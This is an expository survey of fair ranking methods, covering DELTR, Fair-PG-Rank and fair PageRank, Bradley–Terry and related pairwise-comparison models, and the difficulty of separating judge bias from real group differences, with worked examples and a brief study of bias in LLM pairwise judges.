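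Suppose a model reproduced the labels of the six training applicants exactly (9 for b and c, 7 for e and o, 5 for f and 1 for k). The applicants' probabilities of coming first would average 0.31 for the men and 0.02 for the women. If the attention at first place is 1, the penalty is γ times the square of the gap between these averages, or 0.083γ.

DELTR's penalty is one-sided. *FairSearch* (2019), which presents a software tool containing DELTR, points out that the method behaves like an ordinary ranker if the protected group already has the greater exposure. The penalty also ignores the labels, so it leans towards what Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

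If exposure is measured only by the probability of ranking first, training can lower the penalty without changing the order. Dividing all scores by ten, for example, makes the first-place probabilities more even and shrinks the gap from 0.29 to 0.06, although it also worsens the ListNet loss.

Zehlike and colleagues tested DELTR on five tasks. In the expert search, each list had 200 people, and they added a bias against women by placing male experts above female experts and male non-experts above female non-experts. The student tasks used first-year grades as labels and had no artificial bias. They compared DELTR with an ordinary ranker that had access to the group label and a "colour-blind" one that did not.

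| Task and protected group | Group's share | Ranker that uses the group label | Colour-blind ranker | DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding experts on 60 topics: women | 10.5% | Put all women last, including experts | Most accurate, nearly equal exposure | Approached the colour-blind result when γ was large |
| Engineering students: women | 20.2% | Accurate, but placed women lower than their grades warranted | Slightly less accurate, much more exposure for women | Near-equal exposure with a large γ, at some cost in accuracy |
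| Engineering students: public schools | 34.8% | Among the best for accuracy and exposure | Among the worst for both | Same as the ranker that uses the label |
| Law students: women | 43.7% | Marginally the more accurate, but women lost much exposure | Almost as accurate | As accurate as the colour-blind ranker with a large γ |
| Law students: Black students | 6.4% | Put all Black students last, even those with good marks | Most accurate, Black students slightly lower than white students | More exposure, at some cost in accuracy |

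Hiding the group label was the best choice in the expert search and one of the worst for public-school students. Those students had lower entrance scores on average, but did better at university than private-school students with the same scores. A ranker can take this into account only if it is given the type of school. Zehlike and colleagues doubt that any ranker can be truly colour-blind, because other features usually depend on group membership.

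They also tried using FA\*IR to move women up in the training lists before training. In the expert search, a target equal to women's share of the candidates had no effect on the trained ranker. A target ten percentage points higher reversed the bias and pushed women to the top because they were women. DELTR avoids this overshoot because its penalty disappears once exposure is equal.

The best γ depended heavily on the task. Zehlike and colleagues used values from 3,000 to 50 million, partly because the gap between average first-place probabilities is tiny in a long list, and they acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose γ. They also measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so lower accuracy on first-year grades is a real drawback only if those grades are fair.

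### Fair-PG-Rank: learning a lottery

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train a model to produce a probability distribution over rankings instead of a single order. Their method, Fair-PG-Rank, uses the Plackett–Luce model, which draws the first-place candidate with the same probabilities as ListNet, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining candidates. A complete ranking's probability is the product of the probabilities of its draws. If b's score is half a point above c's, b comes ahead of c 62% of the time. Multiplying both scores by four raises this to 88%, so larger gaps between scores make the ranking less random.

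Training maximises

average usefulness of the rankings − λ × average disparity

where usefulness is NDCG and λ sets the weight on fairness. The disparity compares the two groups' exposure per unit of merit:

disparity = max(0, exposure(G) ÷ merit(G) − exposure(H) ÷ merit(H))

Here G is the group with the higher average merit according to the training labels. The disparity is positive only when G gets more attention than its merit warrants. In the alternating order b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o from the admissions example, women get 9% more attention per point than men, but the disparity is zero because men have the higher average score. Singh and Joachims don't count cases where the weaker group gets too much attention, because very weak candidates, like o in the rotation example, get more attention than they merit even in last place.

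Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders, too many to average over. Fair-PG-Rank therefore samples 10 or 25 rankings from the model's current probability distribution. It calculates the usefulness and exposure in each, then changes the model's weights to make the better rankings more likely. This technique, called policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning. Unlike ListNet, Fair-PG-Rank can train directly on measures such as NDCG.

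Singh and Joachims first checked that the technique ranks well without any fairness term. On a public dataset of Yahoo web searches, with nearly 20,000 queries for training and 7,000 for testing, a linear version had an NDCG of 0.761 for the top ten places, compared with 0.759 for a standard linear pairwise method. A small neural network version reached 0.771, but decision trees did better at 0.790.

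They then simulated 100 lists of ten candidates, with an average of eight from a majority and two from a minority. Each candidate's relevance was the sum of two features, but they replaced the second feature with zero for the minority. As λ increased, Fair-PG-Rank relied less on the corrupted feature and ranked more randomly, and the disparity fell. They also trained an ordinary model to estimate relevance and re-ranked its output with their 2018 exposure method. Tightening that method's constraint made the rankings less fair, because the re-ranking treated the minority's underestimated relevance as true. DELTR had little effect on the disparity.

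The simulation suits Fair-PG-Rank because only a feature is wrong and the labels are correct, so the method can learn from the labels that minority candidates are better than their features suggest. If recruiters had given minority candidates low labels, the method would have treated those labels as merit and allocated exposure accordingly. For this reason, the survey by Zehlike and colleagues classes it with "what you see is what you get". The survey also questions whether comparing Fair-PG-Rank with DELTR is meaningful, since the two methods define unfair exposure differently and address different kinds of bias.

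### Fair in training, unfair on new lists

Both methods limit unfairness on the training lists, but applicants appear on new lists, where the limit may not hold. On the Yahoo data, Fair-PG-Rank's results did carry over to new lists, and its training and test curves overlapped. That experiment used a large training set and aimed for fairness between individual documents.

Konstantinov and Lampert prove a general guarantee for a simpler design, which adds a penalty for unequal treatment of groups to a pointwise squared loss. The guarantee covers parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, none of which depends on an item's exact position. With high probability, unfairness on future lists is at most the unfairness in training plus a term that shrinks roughly as √(log N ÷ N) for N training queries. This term is larger when one group is small.

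The guarantee improves with more data, but it is very loose. Suppose there are a million queries with ten items each, the smaller group makes up 30% of items, and the model is about as flexible as a weighted sum of ten features. The formula then gives an extra term of 0.48 at 95% confidence for the parity gap, which cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 queries the term is about 4, so the guarantee gives no information about the gap.

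Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments are more encouraging. On 652 queries from an academic search engine, they compared papers by senior and less senior authors and measured how much each method could cut unfairness without significantly reducing ranking quality. The largest cut, averaged over three fairness measures and several group definitions, was 39% for their method, 26% for DELTR and 41% for FA\*IR. But averaged over all settings of the fairness parameter that kept ranking quality, their method cut unfairness by 27% and DELTR by 14%, while FA\*IR increased it by 1%. On about a million web questions, with groups based on the type of web address, their method cut unfairness by 24% on average, while FA\*IR increased it by 79%. DELTR's software could not handle a dataset of that size. These figures are weak evidence about which method is fairer in general, because they all use the measures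 that Konstantinov and Lampert's method trains on, which the other two were not designed for.

One variant applied the penalty to each query separately instead of across all of them. On the academic data, it increased unfairness by 3% on average. With about seven papers per query, a single list gives little evidence of how a ranker treats a group.

### What scoring candidates one by one cannot do

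DELTR, Fair-PG-Rank and the Google recommender to which Beutel and colleagues added a penalty all score each candidate independently of the rest of the list. Scoring this way is standard at companies such as LinkedIn and Airbnb. It works well for usefulness, which is the sum of each candidate's contribution, but not for fairness between groups, which depends on who else is in the list. Singh and colleagues prove that such scores cannot achieve every trade-off between the two, using lists of equally good candidates where sorting by score puts one group entirely ahead of the other.

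An alternating order can leave a much smaller gap between the groups' average attention than either sort. The table shows this gap for lists of three, with the usual attention weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

| Order | One A and two Bs | Two As and one B |
|---|---|---|
| All As first | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| All Bs first | 0.315 | 0.435 |
| Alternating | 0.12 (B, A, B) | 0.12 (A, B, A) |

Sorting by score always leaves a gap of at least 0.315, while alternating leaves 0.12. If both kinds of list are equally common, any fixed score leaves an average gap of 0.375. The candidates are equally good, so all these orders are equally useful, and the extra unfairness of sorting by score brings no benefit.

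Randomness helps only a little here if fairness is measured by the gap in each list a reader sees. A Plackett–Luce lottery that gives everyone the same score produces an average gap of 0.29, and unequal scores can barely improve on that. But if fairness compares the average attention each group gets over many draws, as in Fair-PG-Rank, the same lottery is perfectly fair. Which measure is more suitable depends on how often the same search is repeated.

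They also consider fairness across different queries, in a small example with lists of eight. Among rankings with no unfairness, the best fixed score reached a usefulness of 11.75, against 13.21 for a supposedly optimal method that ordered each list separately. However, when usefulness had 80% or 90% of the weight, the fixed score did slightly better than this method. That would be impossible if the method were truly optimal, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

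In simulated lists of nine candidates, the loss was largest when both groups were equally relevant. It disappeared as their relevance diverged, because usefulness then determined the order.

### Re-ranking against a trained scorer

Singh and colleagues compared a Plackett–Luce model, trained on a weighted sum of usefulness and fairness, with two ways of building each list from estimated relevance. The greedy method fills the list from the top. For each place, it tries the best remaining candidate from each group and keeps the one that gives the better trade-off between usefulness and fairness so far. For the three candidates above, with all the weight on fairness, it finds the alternating order. Beam search is similar but keeps several partial lists (four gave the best results), so a list that looks slightly worse early on can still be chosen.

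The synthetic lists of eight were short enough to check every possible order. The Plackett–Luce model did no better than the best fixed score, and both fell well short of the optimum. The greedy method came close to the optimum when usefulness had more than half the weight, and beam search came closer still when fairness mattered more.

On the COMPAS data, Singh and colleagues treated the tool's violence risk score as relevance and compared African-American and Caucasian defendants in lists of ten. Beam search did at least as well as the Plackett–Luce model at every setting, and clearly better when fairness had more than 80% of the weight. But the re-ranking methods used relevance estimates from boosted decision trees, while the Plackett–Luce model was linear, so part of the advantage may come from better estimates.

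Their test on 100,000 film ratings supports this suspicion. Greedy and beam search did about as well as the Plackett–Luce model when a linear model estimated relevance, and better only when boosted trees did. On German credit data, both re-ranking methods did better than the Plackett–Luce model with relevance estimates from a simple logistic regression, but the researchers had added randomness to the re-ranking to cope with poor estimates. The synthetic test is therefore the clearest evidence that scoring itself is the obstacle. The film data suggest a practical benefit of keeping relevance estimation separate from re-ranking, since an engineer can improve the relevance model or change the fairness setting without retraining everything.

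Singh and colleagues acknowledge that re-ranking needs relevance estimates and that a model that also learned something else might do better. Their proofs do not cover fairness rules about the scores themselves, such as a rule that nobody should be able to guess a candidate's group from the score. For such rules, training a fair scorer may be enough. The framework also excludes some measures of usefulness, such as mean average precision, though Singh and colleagues expect similar gaps there.

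## Ranking from pairwise comparisons: only who beat whom is given

If the college has only its readers' preferences between pairs of files, it has to estimate each candidate's merit from wins and losses. Each estimate applies only to that candidate, unlike a learned ranker's feature weights, which apply to every candidate.

Rank aggregation, which combines several complete rankings into one, is a different task. If three readers each rank all eight applicants, every reader's list covers all 28 pairs and cannot contradict itself. Separate pairwise comparisons may miss some pairs or contradict each other. If they covered every pair without contradiction, any sorting method would produce the ranking.

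### The comparison graph

The methods below all start from a network that Ahnert and colleagues call the comparison graph. Each candidate is a node, and two candidates are linked if somebody has compared them. The link from i to j has a weight A(i, j), the share of their comparisons that j won, so the heavier link points to the candidate who won more often. The weights in the two directions add up to 1, or are both 0 if nobody has compared the two candidates.

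Suppose there are three candidates, P, Q and R, and each pair is compared ten times. P beats Q seven times, Q beats R seven times, and P beats R eight times.

| Link from | to P | to Q | to R | Sum (losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 1.5 |
| Sum (wins) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |

The weights leave out how much evidence lies behind them: seven wins in ten and 700 in 1,000 both give 0.7.

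### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(λⱼ − λᵢ))

where λ is the logarithm of π and plays the part of latent quality. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers have since used it for wine tasting, journal citations and the development of language models. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which usually fits almost identically.

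The model is strict about how results fit together, because the odds have to multiply. If P beats Q at odds of 7 to 3 and Q beats R at 7 to 3, P should beat R at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. The recorded figure is 80%, so no set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. With W(i, j) for the number of times i beat j, that means maximising the log-likelihood

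ℓ = the sum, over all pairs, of W(i, j) × log P(i beats j) + W(j, i) × log P(j beats i)

At the maximum, where the slope of ℓ is zero, each candidate's expected number of wins equals the actual number. P won 15 of 20 comparisons, Q won 10 and R won 5. The values of λ that give these totals are 0.76, 0 and −0.76, and the fitted chances are 68% for P over Q, 68% for Q over R and 82% for P over R.

The fitted strengths therefore depend only on how many times each candidate won and who met whom. If every pair meets equally often, the model ranks candidates by their wins. If d beats e, e beats f and f beats d once each, all three get the same strength, because the model treats the cycle as chance. When schedules are unequal, the ranking can differ from the order by wins, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more.

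Zermelo also found a simple way to compute the strengths. It starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces each πᵢ with i's number of wins divided by the sum, over i's comparisons, of 1 ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ). *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives a similar procedure that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the candidates' strengths is not always finite. If b wins every comparison, raising b's strength always makes the results more probable, so the estimate has no upper limit. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states the exact condition for a finite estimate, which goes back to Zermelo and to Ford in 1957. For every way of dividing the candidates into two sets, someone in each set must have beaten someone in the other. The same problem can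 affect groups. If readers compare only three pairs of a man and a woman and prefer the man each time, the estimated gap between men and women grows without limit.

### David's score

David's score needs no model and no iteration. For each candidate it adds up the win shares, w, and the loss shares, l, and then makes an adjustment for the quality of the opponents:

score(i) = wᵢ + w̄ᵢ − lᵢ − l̄ᵢ

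Here w̄ᵢ is the sum of i's win shares, each multiplied by that opponent's w, and l̄ᵢ is the sum of i's loss shares, each multiplied by that opponent's l. Beating a frequent winner therefore adds more to w̄ than beating a frequent loser, and losing to a frequent loser adds more to l̄ than losing to a frequent winner. For P, w̄ is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1, and l̄ is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6.

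| | w | w̄ | l | l̄ | David's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

Animal behaviour researchers use the score to work out which animals dominate a group. *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies* computes it from contests between mice in a tube and leaves out pairs that never met.

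A candidate's score depends only on its opponents and their opponents, which is the method's main weakness. Suppose three much weaker candidates, X, Y and Z, meet only each other, with the same results as P, Q and R. X then gets 1.5, the same as P. Linking the two sets with one comparison helps but distorts the scores in another way. If R meets X and wins nine times in ten, the scores become 2.2 for P, 0.6 for both Q and R, −0.6 for both X and Y, and −2.2 for Z. R now ties with Q, who beats R 70% of the time, only because R has an extra, weak opponent. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the six in the order P, Q, R, X, Y, Z.

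### Rank Centrality: a walk towards winners

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, use the whole graph at once. They imagine someone walking from candidate to candidate, who tends to move from losers to winners. The chance of stepping from i to j is

A(i, j) ÷ d

where d is the largest number of opponents that any candidate has. Otherwise the walker stays put. A candidate's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

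With P, Q and R, d is 2. From P the walker moves to Q with probability 0.15 and to R with probability 0.10, and stays with probability 0.75. From R the walker moves to P with probability 0.40 and to Q with probability 0.35. In the long run the walker spends 59% of the time at P, 27% at Q and 13% at R. The Bradley–Terry strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13.

The model explains this closeness. If it holds and the observed win shares are exact, a walker whose time at each candidate is proportional to that candidate's strength steps from i to j at a rate proportional to πᵢ × πⱼ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ). The formula is the same with i and j exchanged, so the traffic between any two candidates balances and the shares of time never change. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Dividing wins by comparisons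 left an error that repeat comparisons did not remove, because it ignores who the opponents were.

### How many comparisons, and between whom

A method that uses the whole graph can place two candidates relative to each other only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If the readers compare men only with men and women only with women, the data cannot show how to merge the two rankings, however many comparisons they make. David's score will still produce a single list, but its ordering of men relative to women will be meaningless.

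Negahban and colleagues show that if pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to n log n for n candidates, and that Rank Centrality needs only slightly more. The log n factor arises because every candidate must be compared at least once. If readers draw 3,000 random pairs from 1,000 candidates, each candidate has six opponents on average, but two or three will probably have none. With about 6,900 pairs (1,000 × log 1,000), or 1.4% of the 499,500 possible pairs, the expected number with no opponents falls to about 0.001. The result gives only the rate of growth, so a reliable ranking may take several times as many pairs.

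The graph must be connected, but accuracy also depends on how many comparisons there are and which candidates they pair. For a given number of candidates, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. In the six-candidate example, everything known about how P compares with X depends on the ten comparisons between R and X. Negahban and colleagues recommend choosing pairs so that the graph has no such bottleneck. By the measure that Bong and Rinaldo use, a comparison that one side wins 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one between equals.

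### GNNRank: learning who resembles whom

A third family of methods places two candidates close together if they beat the same people and lose to the same people. An earlier method, SerialRank, counts these agreements and arranges the candidates along a line using an eigenvector (the Fiedler vector) of a matrix built from the counts. It works well when comparisons are plentiful and consistent. *GNNRank* (He, Gan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the counts with similarities that a graph neural network learns from the comparison graph. Training needs no true ranking, since the loss grows when the estimated order contradicts recorded results. On ten collections of real data, including football matches and academic hiring, GNNRank matched and often beat eleven older methods. He and colleagues report the best of several variants for each collection, which makes the method look somewhat better than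 it is. Their main measure on real data is agreement with the comparisons themselves, so a method that perfectly reproduced prejudiced judgements would get a perfect score.

### Fairness-Aware PageRank: reserving part of the walk

None of the methods so far uses group labels. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) adds them to PageRank, the algorithm Google introduced to rank web pages. PageRank also scores nodes by the time a walker spends at them, but its walker restarts at a random node in typically 15% of steps and follows a random link in the rest. Its results can be lopsided. In a network of American political blogs, left-leaning blogs made up 48% of the nodes but received 33% of the PageRank.

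In the fair version, the user chooses a share φ of the walk for the protected group. One method, which the paper calls locally fair, makes every step land on a protected node with probability φ, so the share over the whole walk is also φ. Suppose a node links to one protected node and four others, and φ is 1/2. The simplest rule gives the protected neighbour probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. An alternative gives each of the five neighbours 1/8 and sends the walker to protected nodes anywhere in the network with the remaining probability of 3/8.

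Ahnert and colleagues tested the method on comparison data in 2026. They draw a separate link from loser to winner for each comparison and give the two groups equal shares. They use the alternative rule and divide the remaining probability among the members of a group in proportion to their ordinary PageRank. Because the links stay separate, 700 wins in 1,000 comparisons carry more weight than 7 in 10, whereas the comparison graph treats them the same because it uses shares of wins.

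Giving equal shares to groups of equal size assumes that the groups are equal on average, as in "we're all equal". If four women share half of the walk and eight men share the other half, the average woman's score is twice the average man's, so φ has to match the group sizes to express the same assumption when they are unequal. A fair total also does not guarantee fair places in the ranking. If four women score 0.41, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 and four men score 0.125 each, both groups have half of the walk, but the women take first place and the last three. *FairRARI* (2026), a later framework for fair PageRank, notes that nobody had systematically examined whether the fairness criterion in earlier work was adequate.

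### Two ways in for bias

Ahnert and colleagues write that group bias can enter either in selecting who is compared or in the judgement itself. They divide selection bias into three kinds. In representation bias, the comparisons include too few members of a group. In popularity bias, items near the top of a list are compared more often. In self-selection bias, people keep themselves out, as when students whose parents did not go to college do not apply for a scholarship.

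The selection of comparisons can do harm even if every judge is impartial. Suppose a woman and a man would each win 60% of comparisons against typical opponents, but the man gets twenty comparisons and the woman two. The woman has a 64% chance of winning no more than half of hers, and so looking average or worse despite being above average. The man's chance is 24%. If the organisers invite the apparent winners back for further rounds, she may never get the chance to correct the impression.

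A short record can also raise someone's rank. The woman has a 36% chance of a perfect record, which the man will almost never get. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, Rank Centrality put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett in the first two places, although each had entered only one race. The researchers suggest adding imaginary wins to both sides of a comparison, which pulls short records towards an even one. This prevents flukes, but if women have the shorter records, it also pulls the best women towards the middle of the ranking.

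To illustrate biased judgement, suppose that P is a man, Q and R are women, and readers see every woman's latent quality as 0.76 lower than it is. The estimates were 0.76 for P, 0 for Q and −0.76 for R. Adding 0.76 back for the women gives 0.76, 0.76 and 0, so P and Q are equally good, and Q should win half of their comparisons instead of three in ten. The comparisons between Q and R are unaffected, since the error is the same for both. Such bias can arise without prejudice against particular people. Ahnert and colleagues give the example of a candidate from a poor family who loses comparisons for a managerial job because they lack the manners that judges expect.

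More data helps with only one of the two kinds of bias. Eighteen more comparisons for the woman with the short record would put her on the same footing as the man. But if the readers compared P and Q a million times, P would still win about 70%, and the result would look the same as if P really were better. A method that adjusts for each judge's prejudice has to know which judge made which comparison, and many datasets do not record that.

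### What the estimated scores mean

These methods produce numbers that look like the scores in score-based ranking, but they are estimates on a scale partly set by convention. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences in λ affect the chance of winning, so adding 5 to everyone's λ changes nothing. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero by a rule, such as making the values add up to 0. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that many such rules work equally well for making the estimate unique. If analysts use π instead, the zero is meaningful but the unit is arbitrary, because doubling every strength does not change the odds. David's scores always add up to 0, and their size depends on the number of candidates. Someone who beats everyone in a fully consistent contest gets 3 among three candidates and 28 among eight.

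As with the applicants' marks, the choice of scale can reverse a verdict about whether exposure is proportional to merit, even though the comparisons stay the same. In a ranking with P first, Q second and R third, and the usual logarithmic discount, the women's exposure per unit of merit is 1.64 times the man's if merit means π. If merit means λ, the ratio depends on where the zero is placed. It is 1.03 if R has a merit of 1 and 0.63 if R has a merit of 10.

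The estimates can also be systematically off. To avoid infinite strengths, analysts often confine λ to a fixed range. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) shows that this underrates the best candidates and overrates the worst. The paper simulates 25 items with true values spread evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons of each pair, and averages the estimates over 5,000 runs. When estimates are confined to that same range, an item whose true value is 1 can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high, so its average estimate is too low. Letting the estimates range from −2 to 2 removed most of the error, and Wang and colleagues prove that the wider range keeps the best possible rate of accuracy. With the narrower range, a rule that gives out attention in proportion to estimated merit would give the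 people at the top too little, whatever their group. Measures that use only the order and the group labels avoid the problem of scale.

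## Whether the data can separate bias from a real difference between groups

When readers prefer the man in most man–woman pairs, they may be prejudiced, or the men may be stronger candidates. The right ranking depends on which explanation is true, but both can produce the same comparisons. Given scores and training labels have the same problem, though it is easiest to prove in the Bradley–Terry model.

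### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose a man and a woman have the same latent quality, but readers see every woman's quality as 1 lower than it is. The man then wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. He also wins 73% of the time if the readers are impartial and his quality really is 1 higher.

Adding candidates and comparisons does not help. Let λ be a candidate's true quality, let x be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let θ be the amount that readers add to a woman's quality, so that a penalty of 1 means θ = −1. Then

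P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[(λⱼ + θxⱼ) − (λᵢ + θxᵢ)])

Now pick any number δ, raise every woman's λ by δ and lower θ by δ. Each candidate's perceived quality becomes

(λ + δx) + (θ − δ)x = λ + θx

which is what it was before. Every winning chance therefore stays the same, for every pair and any number of repetitions. Choosing δ = −1 turns the prejudiced readers of the example into impartial ones and the equal woman into a weaker one. Comparisons between two women or two men contain no information about θ, because it cancels. Mixed pairs reveal only the sum of the bias and the real gap.

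The ordinary model does not determine the zero of its scale. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one suitable constraint fixes the zero if the comparison graph is connected. Adding a group bias leaves a second number undetermined, so the model needs a second constraint.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove the same result for language models that compare pairs of answers. These judges tend to prefer elaborate answers. Adding an elaboration term to the Bradley–Terry model can't measure this bias, because no set of comparisons can separate it from quality. The formula is the one above, with x marking elaborate answers instead of women, plus a term for preferring whichever answer comes first. Comparisons can separate this position bias from quality, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

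They also tested this on real verdicts. They fixed the elaboration bias at a series of values, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the log-likelihood of the best fit, which measures how well it explains the verdicts. If the verdicts contained any information about the bias, some values would fit better than others. In 48 sets of answers, judged by four openly available models, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places at every value, whether a set had 240 comparisons or 6,320.

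### The same gap in scores and labels

With given scores, the officer sees each woman's true total minus some understatement. If the understatement is 0, the men really are 3 points ahead on average. If it is 3, the groups are equal, and if it is 5, the women are 2 points ahead. The marks are fully consistent with all three possibilities.

Training labels have the same weakness. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a model that perfectly predicts a label consisting of the true value plus an error. The model inherits the difference between the groups' average errors, multiplied by a factor that ranges from 0, if the features reveal nothing about an applicant's sex, to 1, if they reveal it completely. Comparing applicants with the same features doesn't settle whether the labels are biased either, because women who get lower labels than men with the same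 marks may differ in something the features leave out.

Unequal error rates can also come from either bias or a real difference between groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs 10%. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A predictor that flags every professional wrongly flags 53% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 1% of the second group's. These error rates look grossly unfair even though the predictor treats the same kind of thief identically in both groups.

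*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) compared how biased data and a real difference between groups affect programs that look for unusual records. In one case, the experimenters removed some of one group's outliers from the data, as if nobody had recorded them. In the other, the groups really did have different rates of outliers. The unfair results were much the same in both cases.

### Assuming that the groups are equal

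The simplest way to separate bias from a real difference is to assume that the groups have the same average quality. Any gap in average perceived quality is then bias, and subtracting it gives the corrected ranking. Ahnert and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in their work on biased comparisons. If the groups do differ in average quality, the correction removes a real difference.

Xu and colleagues show that debiasing software can make the same assumption without its users noticing. The software chooses among equally good fits using a prior, a built-in preference for small values. They derive that, with this prior, the software attributes to bias the part of perceived quality that correlates with elaboration, shrunk slightly towards zero. This is correct only if true quality is unrelated to elaboration.

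One test of the correction used answers about the Moon, built so that elaboration and quality were unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B's uncorrected ranking found half of the five best answers, and the corrected ranking found 82%. The correction raised this share by 20 to 27 percentage points for four other cheap judges, though only Llama and one other had enough data for a significant result. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, which depended mainly on the size of the bias and the number of items.

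### Knowing who judged: BARP

A record of who judged which pair lets an analyst compare the judges with each other. Ferrara's thesis contains a method for this called BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons), which Ferrara and four co-authors published in 2024. It gives each judge k a separate bias θₖ:

P(k prefers i to j) = exp(λᵢ + θₖxᵢ) ÷ [exp(λᵢ + θₖxᵢ) + exp(λⱼ + θₖxⱼ)]

Here x marks the members of one group, and either group will do, so nobody has to name a protected group. The log-likelihood to maximise is

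ℓ = − the sum, over all judges k and all pairs in which k preferred i to j, of log(1 + exp[(λⱼ + θₖxⱼ) − (λᵢ + θₖxᵢ)])

The algorithm starts with every quality and every bias at zero. It then alternates between adjusting the qualities with the biases fixed and adjusting the biases with the qualities fixed, until the slopes are nearly zero. Adding parameters extends it to several attributes, or to intersections such as Black women.

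Ferrara and co-authors tested BARP on 100 simulated items, 70 from one group and 30 from the other, with 50 judges who each compared 100 random pairs. When they drew the judges' biases evenly from −5 to 5, BARP's estimates had a mean squared error below 0.3, or a typical error of about half a point. They measured ranking accuracy by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. The other methods became less accurate as the average or spread of the judges' biases grew, while BARP's accuracy hardly changed.

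*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced one competing method, FactorBT. It assumes that a judge sometimes ignores quality and reacts only to features known to be irrelevant, such as an item's position on the screen. When some judges strongly favoured one group and others the opposite group, FactorBT wrongly classified these judges as deliberately giving wrong answers.

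The proof that comparisons cannot reveal bias still holds, although these results seem to contradict it. If the quality of everyone in the marked group rises by δ and every judge's bias falls by δ, then, as before, λ + θₖx stays the same for every judge, and so does the likelihood. The table shows this for a man and a woman with two judges.

| Woman's quality minus the man's | Bias of judge 1 towards women | Bias of judge 2 towards women | Man wins with judge 1 | Man wins with judge 2 |
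|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 88% | 50% |
| −2 | 0 | +2 | 88% | 50% |

The verdicts show that judge 1 is 2 points harsher on women than judge 2, but not whether judge 1 is prejudiced against women or judge 2 is prejudiced in their favour. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between judges' biases, and nothing in BARP's likelihood determines the absolute levels. Different sets of biases fit equally well, and which one the algorithm returns depends on its starting values and steps.

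To separate bias from a real difference, Ferrara and co-authors assume that true quality does not differ systematically between groups. This was true in their simulation, which drew both groups' qualities from the same distribution. BARP's success against a large average bias therefore depends on the assumption. Its success against a wide spread of biases is better evidence for the method, because the comparisons can reveal differences between judges. In the test of individual estimates, the average bias, which the comparisons cannot determine, was close to zero. A user of BARP should impose the assumption explicitly by choosing δ so that the groups' average qualities match.

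The paper then applies the method to 250,249 pairs of face photographs, in which 4,091 online workers had judged which person was older. The estimated biases clustered around zero, with some workers tending to judge men as older and others women. The true ages, which BARP did not use, supported these estimates. Workers with a high estimated bias towards judging men as older more often judged a younger man to be older than an older woman, while errors in same-sex pairs were unrelated to the estimate. The dataset balances ages between the sexes, so the equal-groups assumption was reasonable here. The paper interprets the biases in years, but they are on the model's log-odds scale, so a bias of 1 need not mean one year.

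The law-school data are a case where the assumption is doubtful. Ferrara and co-authors took 1,000 American students and treated the admission test (LSAT), undergraduate grades and first-year law grades as three judges. In 10,000 random pairs, each judge's preferred student was the one with the higher mark. The last row of the table comes from a further calculation that moves the average race bias into the students' quality.

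| Estimated bias | LSAT | Undergraduate grades | First-year law grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.33 | −0.36 | 0.07 |
| Race | −1.53 | −0.73 | −1.79 |
| Race, after the shift | −0.18 | 0.62 | −0.44 |

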